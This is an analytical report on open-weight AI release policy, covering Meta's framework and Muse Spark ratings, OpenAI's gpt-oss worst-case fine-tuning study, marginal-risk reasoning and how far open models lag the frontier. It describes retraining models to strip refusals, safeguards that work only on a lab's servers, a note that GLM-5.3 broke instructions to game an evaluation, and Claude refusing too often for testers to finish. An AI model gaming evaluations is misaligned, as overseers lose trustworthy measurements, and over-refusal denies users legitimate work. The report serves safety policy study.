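Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. For each danger, Meta describes threat scenarios, such as a small group with little training managing complex laboratory work. It then gives each new frontier model one of three ratings, based on what the model could do without safeguards:

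- **Moderate or lower:** The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario, so Meta can release it.
- **High:** Releasing the model could substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta will release it only with safeguards that bring the risk down to moderate or lower.
- **Critical:** Even developing the model further could contribute to a scenario, or releasing it would make one possible in a way that Meta can't prevent. Meta then also restricts access to the weights inside the company.

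Meta uses these levels for both open and closed releases. When testing a closed model, it considers only attackers who can send requests, but for an open-weight model it also considers those who can train the model further. Meta therefore commits to training open-weight models on the dangerous subject to estimate how capable an attacker could make them.

Meta's rules on cyberattacks show how testing a retrained copy of a model can affect its release. Meta starts with fairly simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates it high and runs harder tests, such as breaking into a simulated corporate network without setting off an alarm. Suppose a chatbot solves 70% of the puzzles in each category, but a retrained copy solves 80%. Meta could release the chatbot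 straight away but would have to run the harder tests before publishing the weights.

Meta's framework allows it to consider factors other than the safety rating when deciding whether to publish a model, so it can keep a model with a good rating closed for business reasons.

### Safeguards that don't survive a download

A lab can block requests and watch for suspicious users only while it runs the model itself. If a model is highly capable at cyberattacks, Meta's framework calls for retesting it with the safeguards "available for the given deployment scenario". On that wording, safeguards that exist only in Meta's API should not count towards an open release.

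Developers train refusals into the weights, but that does not make refusals much more durable. OpenAI's researchers reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. As an example, Meta says it might require a model with a high biological rating to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40% when users try common tricks to get around its refusals. A chatbot could pass this test even if a retrained copy of its weights would fail.

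For an open-weight model, the risk rating before safeguards matters most. Meta can publish the weights if the model's risk would still be rated moderate or lower after an attacker retrained it. To publish anything more dangerous, Meta would need a safeguard that still works after the weights are downloaded. This release threshold is stricter than the one for a chatbot.

### Who approves a release at Meta

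Under the framework, either of two Meta executives, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk, can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. In his August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. Meta was therefore giving its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

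*Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026) reports that a new committee of the board will do this work. Heath considers the committee a meaningful check, but notes that Zuckerberg's special voting shares let him effectively choose who sits on the board. He says the test will be whether the committee can stop a release when commercial pressure is greatest. For open weights, the committee's power over the criteria may matter more than its reviews, because directors who wanted to be careful could set a stricter standard for weights in advance. That is easier than stopping a launch the company has already announced.

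### The question behind OpenAI's gpt-oss study

Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, estimated possible harm by measuring how often the published model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the wrong test because a determined attacker will change the model first. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, the researchers tried to find out how dangerous such an attacker could make it.

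OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used the company's own training methods to make versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests and were as capable as possible at either biology or cyberattacks. They didn't do the same for AI that speeds up its own development, a third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold.

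OpenAI calls that threshold High. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so the researchers compared gpt-oss with o3. They also compared gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

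### Biology results

The researchers ran four main biology tests. Most used harmless questions about skills that someone making a weapon would also need.

| Test | Task | Experts' score | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
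| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why unpublished procedures failed | Set by 12 scientists with PhDs | Lower | Clearly higher |

The normal version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to respond. The retrained version beat the experts. But it did worse than them at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created extra training material for that weakness. This is somewhat reassuring, because a novice with good written instructions can still fail at the laboratory work.

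The non-profit SecureBio worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on these, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss was mostly behind o3, so these results leave a smaller margin for error. They still don't put gpt-oss above the High threshold, since o3 was itself below it.

### Cyberattack results

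To assess cyberattack risk, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking puzzles and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. They also tested both models on five simulated computer networks, four of which they classed as easy. Neither model broke into any of them without hints.

An attacker can also try more than once. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many while searching public code for flaws on their own computers, but would risk being noticed if they were attacking a live system.

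The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches, faults that have little to do with hacking. Developers are trying to fix these faults to make models better at ordinary programming, so a more useful open model will probably also be better at cyberattacks.

### How far the study can be trusted

Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI says it adopted many of their recommendations. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety problems, but that contest began with the release, so its results could not affect the decision. All five authors worked for OpenAI, which had announced months earlier that it would publish an open model.

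Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training sets were small, they gave the model only basic tools, and some results were too noisy to separate one model from another. Their tests also measured answers to questions and did not show whether a person using gpt-oss could make a weapon.

The researchers didn't retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. Even so, they concluded that gpt-oss added little to the risk from existing open models. OpenAI gave this comparison extra weight because it could do so little after the release. But the researchers warned against relying on the comparison alone, since a series of small steps could eventually bring open models up to High without any single release seeming to matter. They also expected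 that even small open models might reach High if progress continued.

OpenAI could make this comparison because gpt-oss was weaker than a closed model it had already assessed. A lab publishing its best model would have no such model to compare it with. It is therefore easier to make a safety case for a sub-frontier release than for a frontier one, even under identical rules.

Once a lab's closed models are above the threshold, the lab can no longer show that an open model is safe just by showing that it is weaker than them. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product from July 2025, as High in biology. If it built a successor to gpt-oss that was clearly better than o3, it would need more direct evidence that the model was below High.

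### Muse Spark's high rating

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, rates Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards. Meta gave this rating because the model's scores were too good to rule out that it would help someone make a weapon, although Meta had not shown that it would.

One of the tests covers problems in virology experiments. Muse Spark scored 49.7%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while experts average 22% on the original version of the test. Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta's previous family of open models, scored 26.1%. Muse Spark was therefore much more capable in this area than the models whose weights Meta had released.

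Meta also tested knowledge of the main obstacles to making and using such weapons, comparing Muse Spark with three open models that it didn't name:

| Obstacles tested | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 |

The biological result weakens the case for withholding Muse Spark, because a model that scored higher was already free to download. But Muse Spark was well ahead on chemical threats.

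Meta brought the final rating down to moderate or below by adding three kinds of safeguard. The assistant refuses dangerous requests, and Meta's systems deter people who keep trying and monitor users' behavior over time for worrying patterns. In one test, the complete system refused 98% of the dangerous biology questions, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.4.

The last two safeguards depend on Meta's servers, and an attacker with the weights could train away the refusals. Without all three, Muse Spark would still have been rated high risk, so Meta had a reason under its own framework not to publish the weights. According to RedMonk, Meta described the model as unsuitable for open sourcing, which is consistent with this.

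Meta had good reason to think an open release of Muse Spark would be dangerous, but its reports don't measure how dangerous. Meta left out tests of malicious retraining because users had no access to the weights. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a version that reasons for longer and has the same high rating, also omits these tests. Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help skilled groups develop new kinds of biological weapon.

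Muse Spark's cyberattack rating was moderate or lower even before safeguards. The model solved 65.4% of the puzzles in a standard set on the first attempt, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6. It solved none of the ten attack scenarios in another test. Biology and chemistry were therefore the obstacles to publishing the weights, at least under Meta's framework.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

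In October 2026, Meta let anyone download Muse Spark Open, a later version of a model it had considered too dangerous to publish.

Under Meta's framework, moving a model from closed to open release can require an updated safety report. To meet the framework's standard, Meta would have to show that Muse Spark Open stays at moderate risk or lower even after an attacker retrains it.

The extra safety training that Lambert described might have removed some of the model's dangerous knowledge. But if the training only taught the model to refuse more often, an attacker could probably undo it. The April rating reflected uncertainty, so Meta might also have run more demanding tests and found that the rating had been too cautious. Or Meta might have changed its criteria, since the board had just gained the power to approve them.

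Zuckerberg's essay suggests he was less worried about biological and chemical weapons than the April rating implies. He wrote that people had been able to make harmful compounds for decades but had rarely caused serious problems. He recommended humility because there were few precedents, and said Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples appeared. This approach suits a closed model, which Meta can change overnight, better than it suits Muse Spark Open.

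He also thought governments would find it easier to control physical materials than knowledge. If those controls worked, labs could safely publish more capable models, because an attacker with good instructions would still lack the materials. But a lab can't rely on controls that governments haven't yet introduced.

The cost of computing power may provide some protection. Meta's framework allows it to consider whether attackers could afford the computing power they would need, and retraining a model as large as Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, takes far more hardware than running it. However, PyTorch announced on the day of the release that its software supported fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding good results. Businesses need these tools to adapt the model to their work, but the tools also make retraining easier for attackers.

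Anyone with enough computing power can now check Meta's judgement by running a worst-case study like OpenAI's on Muse Spark Open. If the retrained model did no better on dangerous tasks than the released version, that would suggest Meta's extra training had worked. If it quickly matched the first Muse Spark's scores, Meta would need another justification for the release.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

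Because refusals are easy to remove, developers have tried to make models that never learn the most dangerous material. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological information out of the training data for gpt-oss. It also roughly halved the text from several broader biology datasets.

The second step, filtering out some of the biology data, made no obvious difference. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but whose biology data had not been filtered in this way. The two did about equally well on biology tests. The researchers took this as a sign that filtering offers no easy gains and that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. They still listed restoring the filtered documents as one way an attacker might beat their results.

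Halving the data is a weak test of the idea because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues went further by training small models on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the removed material. However, they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool.

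Wallace and colleagues found that most of the improvement in their retrained biology model came from removing refusals and using a web browser. A model trained on filtered data could use a browser to look up some of what it had never learned, so filtering works best for knowledge that is also hard to find online.

Another approach is modular training, which Anthropic has studied with the research company AE Studio. It aims to keep certain knowledge in a separate part of the model, so that the developer can leave that part out. In his July 2026 statement, Amodei called such methods potentially promising.

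If modular training works well, a lab could sell a complete model and publish a version of it that lacks the dangerous biology knowledge. The open version could be almost as good as the paid one at everything else. A lab that still published only a much weaker model would find it harder to cite biological danger as the reason.

Cyberattacks would remain a problem. Attackers and ordinary software companies both need a model that can program, use tools and keep working on a long task, so a developer can't remove these skills without making the model less useful to both. It may be better to make weights resist retraining for harmful purposes. Wallace and colleagues mention research on this but think labs will need new methods to keep open models safe as they improve.

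### Has a safety test stopped an open release?

The clearest evidence would be a case in which a lab set a limit in advance, found that its model exceeded it, and therefore cancelled or delayed publishing the weights. No public case seems to meet all three conditions.

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss twice in the summer of 2025. In June, Altman said his researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. In July, with the launch planned for the following week, he said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because it couldn't take the weights back once they were released. Concern about safety seems to have delayed the release by a few weeks, but OpenAI has not described any bad result that caused the delay. Wallace and colleagues report only that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

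Muse Spark comes closer, because Meta gave it a high rating and didn't publish the weights. But Meta had not tested what an attacker could do by retraining the model, and it was also starting to sell access to its models. It might have kept Muse Spark closed even with a lower rating. Meta's two-month wait before publishing Muse Spark Open is just as hard to interpret, because Meta could have waited for safety reasons, commercial reasons or both.

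Altman's decision to pause Astra 6.1 shows that OpenAI will sometimes delay a product for safety reasons even when it loses sales. But that model was closed, so OpenAI could fix it and launch it later with safeguards on its own servers. A lab whose open model fails a test has fewer ways to fix it, and may quietly drop a release it never announced. Meta's new committee could reveal such cases by publishing its reviews, including those of models it rejected.

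## The argument from what is already available

OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss partly because Wallace and colleagues judged that it would add little to the harm that existing open models made possible. Researchers call this added danger "marginal risk". A lab that argues from marginal risk has to show only that the world would be about as dangerous without the release, not that its model is harmless.

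### Assessing marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing how much open models add to a particular danger. They applied them to automated searches for software flaws and to sexual images of real people made without their consent:

| Step | Finding software flaws | Making sexual images |
|---|---|---|
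| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states | Individuals and online groups, targeting public figures or people they know |
| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already use automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| Describe existing defences | Defenders run the same tools and pay people who report flaws | Online platforms take images down |
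| Look for evidence that open models add risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Several real incidents, using models adapted to depict specific people |
| Consider new defences | AI also helps defenders | Difficult, because the models run on phones and laptops |
| State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

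They concluded that open models added little to the danger from finding software flaws but added considerably to the danger from sexual images. Developers can't recall the weights in either case, so the difference came from how much the models helped people do harm and how well others could defend against it.

How much a release adds depends on the baseline an assessor compares it with. An open model may add a lot to what people can find by searching the web, but little to what they can get from a closed model whose safeguards are easy to evade.

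Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. A model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, may add no risk if the same information is already online. But a lack of evidence that a model adds risk doesn't show that the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their steps can't settle whether to release a model, because they don't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has foreseen.

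Assessments can also go out of date. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Astra is closed, but nobody could rely on the 2024 assessment for an open model with the same abilities.

### The US government's 2024 report

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report President Biden ordered from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), applied the same idea to national policy. It focused on what publishing weights adds to the risks and benefits of AI.

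NTIA considered restricting weights, monitoring them, and either accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised the government not to restrict weights "at this time". Under its plan, officials would collect evidence, evaluate it and, if necessary, limit access to later models.

NTIA was judging the evidence available in 2024 and did not claim to know much about future models. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's warning that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult".

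Comparing a new model with what is already available remains difficult. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison on release day can't show how much harm will follow, because users may later fine-tune away a model's protections. It therefore recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation.

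### When an equally capable model is already free

The argument is appealing because withholding a model does little to stop attackers who can download an equally capable one. But it still deprives hospitals, researchers and small companies of a useful model.

Two models with equal scores may not be equally useful to an attacker. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions that must hold for another release to leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Attackers must know about the existing dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

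Whether attackers would switch to a new open model depends partly on its size. Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves, so if a lab released an equally capable model that fit on one chip, many more attackers could use it, even though it scored no higher than the best open model.

If two models give equally bad medical advice, publishing the second can still harm more people by accident, because more people will receive the advice. A well-known American lab might reach many users who would never have tried the existing model.

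The argument is strongest for a model that is weaker than existing open models at the dangerous task and no easier to run. An overall score can't show this. Meta's first Muse Spark, for example, trailed the best of three open models on tests of overcoming obstacles to making biological weapons, but was well ahead on the tests for chemical weapons.

### A threshold set by competitors

Suppose a lab has a model that scores 60 on some test of dangerous ability, while the best open model scores 50. The lab decides that a ten-point increase is too risky and withholds its model. A month later, a competitor that does no safety testing publishes a model scoring 59. The lab's model would now add only one point, so the lab can publish it, although the model is as dangerous as before.

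The lab's release threshold has risen by nine points because a competitor was less careful. A lab protecting its sales would also raise its threshold when a rival open model improved, so the safety argument and the commercial one can both support the same release.

Williams and colleagues note that this argument is rare in other industries. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. Biologists do sometimes argue that one more laboratory working on a virus adds little risk if several already do, but governments supervise that research closely.

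Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly calls this kind of reasoning a "moving target" that companies set through their own frameworks, without outside oversight. It points out that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

### Five small steps

The problem gets worse when each release becomes the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 50, dangerous ability begins at 65, and labs allow themselves to publish any model up to three points better than the best existing one:

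| Release | Score | Increase over the best existing open model | Increase over the original 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 53 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 56 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 59 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 62 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 65 | 3 | 15 |

The fifth release reaches the dangerous level, although each release added only three points and could have come from a different lab. If the labs had compared every model with the original score of 50, the same three-point limit would have stopped them after the first release.

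*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that when developers compare new models with the riskiest ones already available, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they use this baseline or a world without modern AI.

A good assessment would catch the fifth release, because going from 62 to 65 increases the actual danger far more than the earlier steps did. But tests may not be precise enough to detect this, as OpenAI found with some of its gpt-oss results.

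If danger grows gradually, even perfect tests won't show that any one release is much more dangerous than the last. Suppose each release adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. A lab that would refuse to add five points at once could still help add them one at a time.

### Would open models improve anyway?

A lab can reply that the best open models will keep improving whether or not the lab releases one. They did keep improving after gpt-oss, without a successor from OpenAI. The reply is fairly convincing for a lab whose model is behind the best open one.

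The argument is less convincing for a lab whose release would set a new record. Suppose two labs take turns making the five releases, one every three months, so that the fifth comes a year after the first. If one lab stops and the other keeps publishing every six months, the fifth release comes two years after the first, so the lab that stopped has delayed the danger by a year.

This delay depends on the remaining lab keeping to the three-point limit. If that lab would publish a model scoring 65 as soon as it could train one, the other lab's restraint achieves much less. Moonshot and DeepSeek seem closer to this case, since they publish models close to their best. Even then, withholding a record-setting open model might slow competitors a little, because they couldn't learn from it or train on its outputs.

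### Do small steps give defenders time?

Gradual releases could help defenders prepare and let people notice misuse before models become extremely dangerous. The July 2026 industry letter on Microsoft's website argues that defenders need models about as capable as those attackers use. Hugging Face needed an open model after the July break-in because closed models' safeguards, it said, "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one" (quoted by Brookings).

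But limiting the size of each step doesn't limit how often the steps come. If a lab releases a model every three months, a software company may have time to fix the flaws that each model can find. If a defence against a biological threat takes two years to develop, though, eight more models will come out before it is ready, adding 24 points.

A few months without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that a release is safe. If the release had added a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, there would still be an almost 99% chance that it caused none in the first three months. A lab that wants to give defenders time could do so more directly by giving them access to the model well before publishing the weights.

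### Adding a fixed cap

A lab could keep the three-point limit but also refuse to publish anything above a fixed score. With a cap of 60, it could publish the models scoring 53, 56 and 59, but not the one scoring 62. The cap has to be some way below 65 because tests can underestimate a model. If scores can be four points too low, a model that scores 61 may already be dangerous.

Some companies already measure dangerous capability against a past baseline rather than against competitors' current models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its High threshold for biology by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so better open models published since then don't raise the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its threshold on new kinds of chemical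 and biological weapons.

A cap prevents the cumulative problem only among labs that adopt it. If a competitor publishes a model scoring 66, a lab with a cap of 60 will be withholding models that may add almost no risk, and its managers will probably want to raise the cap. Governments could impose the same cap on everyone, or developers could agree on one, but there is still no common standard.

### Brooks's case against precaution

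In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Ben Brooks, who writes about AI policy, argues against keeping open models less capable than the best closed ones. He says OpenAI and Meta were both coming to accept this gap and using uncertainty about risk to justify it. He warns that if the gap lasts, the result will be "digital feudalism", in which people who need the most capable AI have to rent it from a few companies and can't inspect or adapt it.

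Brooks wants governments to allow powerful open models by default and to restrict one only if evidence makes them confident that it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. He points out that other people can also prevent harm. For example, suppliers can control the ingredients for weapons, and security companies can fix software flaws. If necessary, he would require developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decisions.

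Brooks's proposal would not tie the release threshold to competitors, so a model could be well ahead of every other open model and still be acceptable. But it relies on evidence that may arrive too late. Transformer warns that the dangers of open models may become clear only after a major misuse, which could turn the public against openness. Even someone who shares Brooks's aims might therefore prefer caution.

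*Beyond the Binary* reverses his burden of proof and proposes that developers make a model more open only as they show that doing so is safe. Outside evaluations would help under either approach. The harder case is a model that evaluators have tested thoroughly but are still unsure about. Brooks would generally let the developer publish it, while *Beyond the Binary* would have the developer hold back. This uncertainty favours waiting, because a developer that waits can still publish later but can't undo a release. But if evaluators are always unsure about the newest models, open models will always be behind, as Brooks fears.

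The non-profit SaferAI has challenged the assumption that models behind the frontier are less dangerous. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open model a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. An attacker might therefore get more help from the weaker model.

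Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim is harder to defend now that Meta has rated Muse Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, and OpenAI has placed Astra in its highest category for cyberattacks. Both ratings are judgements about what the models could do rather than evidence of actual catastrophes, so they may not meet his standard of proof.

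### Clauses that refer to competitors

By October 2025, at least six companies' safety frameworks allowed them to consider competitors' models when assessing risk, according to Williams and colleagues. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework has the most explicit clause. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's current policy leave room for similar reasoning:

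| Company | How competitors can affect its requirements | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | It may relax safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones | It must confirm this rigorously, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer |
| Google | It may count a model's added risk as low if similarly capable public models have few safeguards | It must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
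| Anthropic | It doesn't commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry if others won't | If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report |

The other three are less specific. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, which may or may not include other AI models. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its critical rating for cases where a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Under its newer framework, the test is whether a model could substantially contribute to a threat.

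OpenAI's clause would be hard to use for an open release. To remain more protective than a competitor that had published its weights, OpenAI would need safeguards that survived retraining. Google has more freedom because its framework lets it accept weaker protection of a model's weights if it thinks the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks.

Competitors' safety efforts can also make Anthropic's requirements stricter. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match or exceed their overall efforts, delaying its own models if necessary.

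### Has a company used such a clause?

No company seems to have announced that it relaxed its safeguards under one of these clauses. Critics objected to OpenAI's clause when the company introduced it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI didn't need the clause for gpt-oss, which it had judged to be below its High threshold.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level, OpenAI instead announced stronger monitoring and security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Constantin (2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. She also reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, so the clause may change.

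Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, before it had needed the exception. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the replaced version had included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that this situation "has not yet arisen".

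Outsiders might not find out if Google used its clause, because Google can count competitors' weak safeguards in its favour during an ordinary risk assessment, and the clause doesn't require it to disclose this.

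## Whether the release threshold follows dangerous capability

A lab that always publishes a model one tier below its best ties its release threshold to its own progress. But the danger of a published model depends on what people can do with it, which doesn't change when the lab builds a better one.

### When "one tier below" gives the right answer

Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 100, and a lab always publishes a model ten points behind its best:

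| Lab's best model | Model it publishes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 80 | The lab withholds a harmless model |
| 105 | 95 | The lab withholds a dangerous model and publishes a harmless one |
| 120 | 110 | The lab publishes a dangerous model |

The rule works only while the lab's best model scores between 100 and 110. On Epoch's general index, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by eight points in early 2026, or about four months. At that pace of two points a month, the lab's best model would pass through the range in five months. The lab's open models also trail its best by five months, so the rule works for about as long as it delays a release.

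A lab that releases only models below its frontier can withhold a safe model or release a dangerous one, and OpenAI's safety ratings illustrate both errors. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss but kept o3 closed, although it had rated o3 below High for both biology and cyberattacks. If o3 would have stayed below High after an attacker retrained it, keeping it closed had no safety benefit. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cyberattacks, its first model at that level. It had rated the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol High. OpenAI hasn't released the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a lab in its position that released the model one tier below its best would now be doing so, without the monitoring and blocking that OpenAI uses to limit misuse.

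### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI and Raschka measure the capability lag on general indexes. Mozilla instead used data from METR, a research group that rates tasks by how long they would take a person and measures the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

For cyberattacks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index built from security tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks and simulated networks to attack.

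| Ability | Open model | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available each day | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Completing long tasks | Trend across models | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| General | Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyberattacks | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

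Some of these differences come from when the measurement ends. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber index. Closed models first passed that score in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights around the end of August, so the lag at release was four to five months. The lag had grown by October because GLM-5.3 was still the best open model.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI treated the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. The lag may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers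 tune open models to well-known tests, or because the models saw some of the questions in training.

These figures describe the best open models from any company, except for Ergo, which is the best from an American company. They don't show where OpenAI or Google stops releasing weights. OpenAI's best open model still seems to be gpt-oss-120b, and on Epoch's central estimates a closed model had matched its score by December 2024. OpenAI's open models are therefore about two years behind the frontier, compared with only a few months for the best open models from any company.

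### When an open model might match Astra

If open models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one should match Astra in March or April 2027, counting from OpenAI's announcement on 1 September 2026. AISI's shortest estimate of the lag, four months, would move the date to January. Through most of 2025 AISI measured a lag of six to ten months, and a ten-month lag would move the date to July.

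The same method would have worked fairly well for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and described as the first able to build sophisticated, complete cyberattack tools on its own. Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Assuming a lag of six to seven months, the method would have predicted an equally capable open model in October or November.

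GLM-5.3 came out in August, five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's cyber index. In the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged that it too was strong at building complete attacks. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed AISI's hardest one.

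Extrapolating from the scores gives a wider range of dates. Astra scored 171 on the cyber index, so an open model has to score 11 points higher than GLM-5.3 to match it. The best closed models gained 14 points between March and September 2026, but only six of those came after April. If open models improve at the March-to-September pace, they will match Astra in early 2027. At the slower pace since April, they will match it around the middle of that year.

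Several things could make the forecast wrong:

- **Less copying:** In his July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei argued that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Tighter controls on distillation and chips could lengthen the lag. OpenAI has also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, which gives competitors fewer outputs to learn from.
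- **Direct training:** Z.ai didn't have to rely on copying. It let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). More training of this kind could shorten the lag.
- **A decision not to publish:** A Chinese lab might train a model as good as Astra and keep it closed, either by choice or because its government told it to.
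- **Misleading scores:** Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores on the cyber index come from only a few tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model broke instructions in an evaluation by the security company Irregular.
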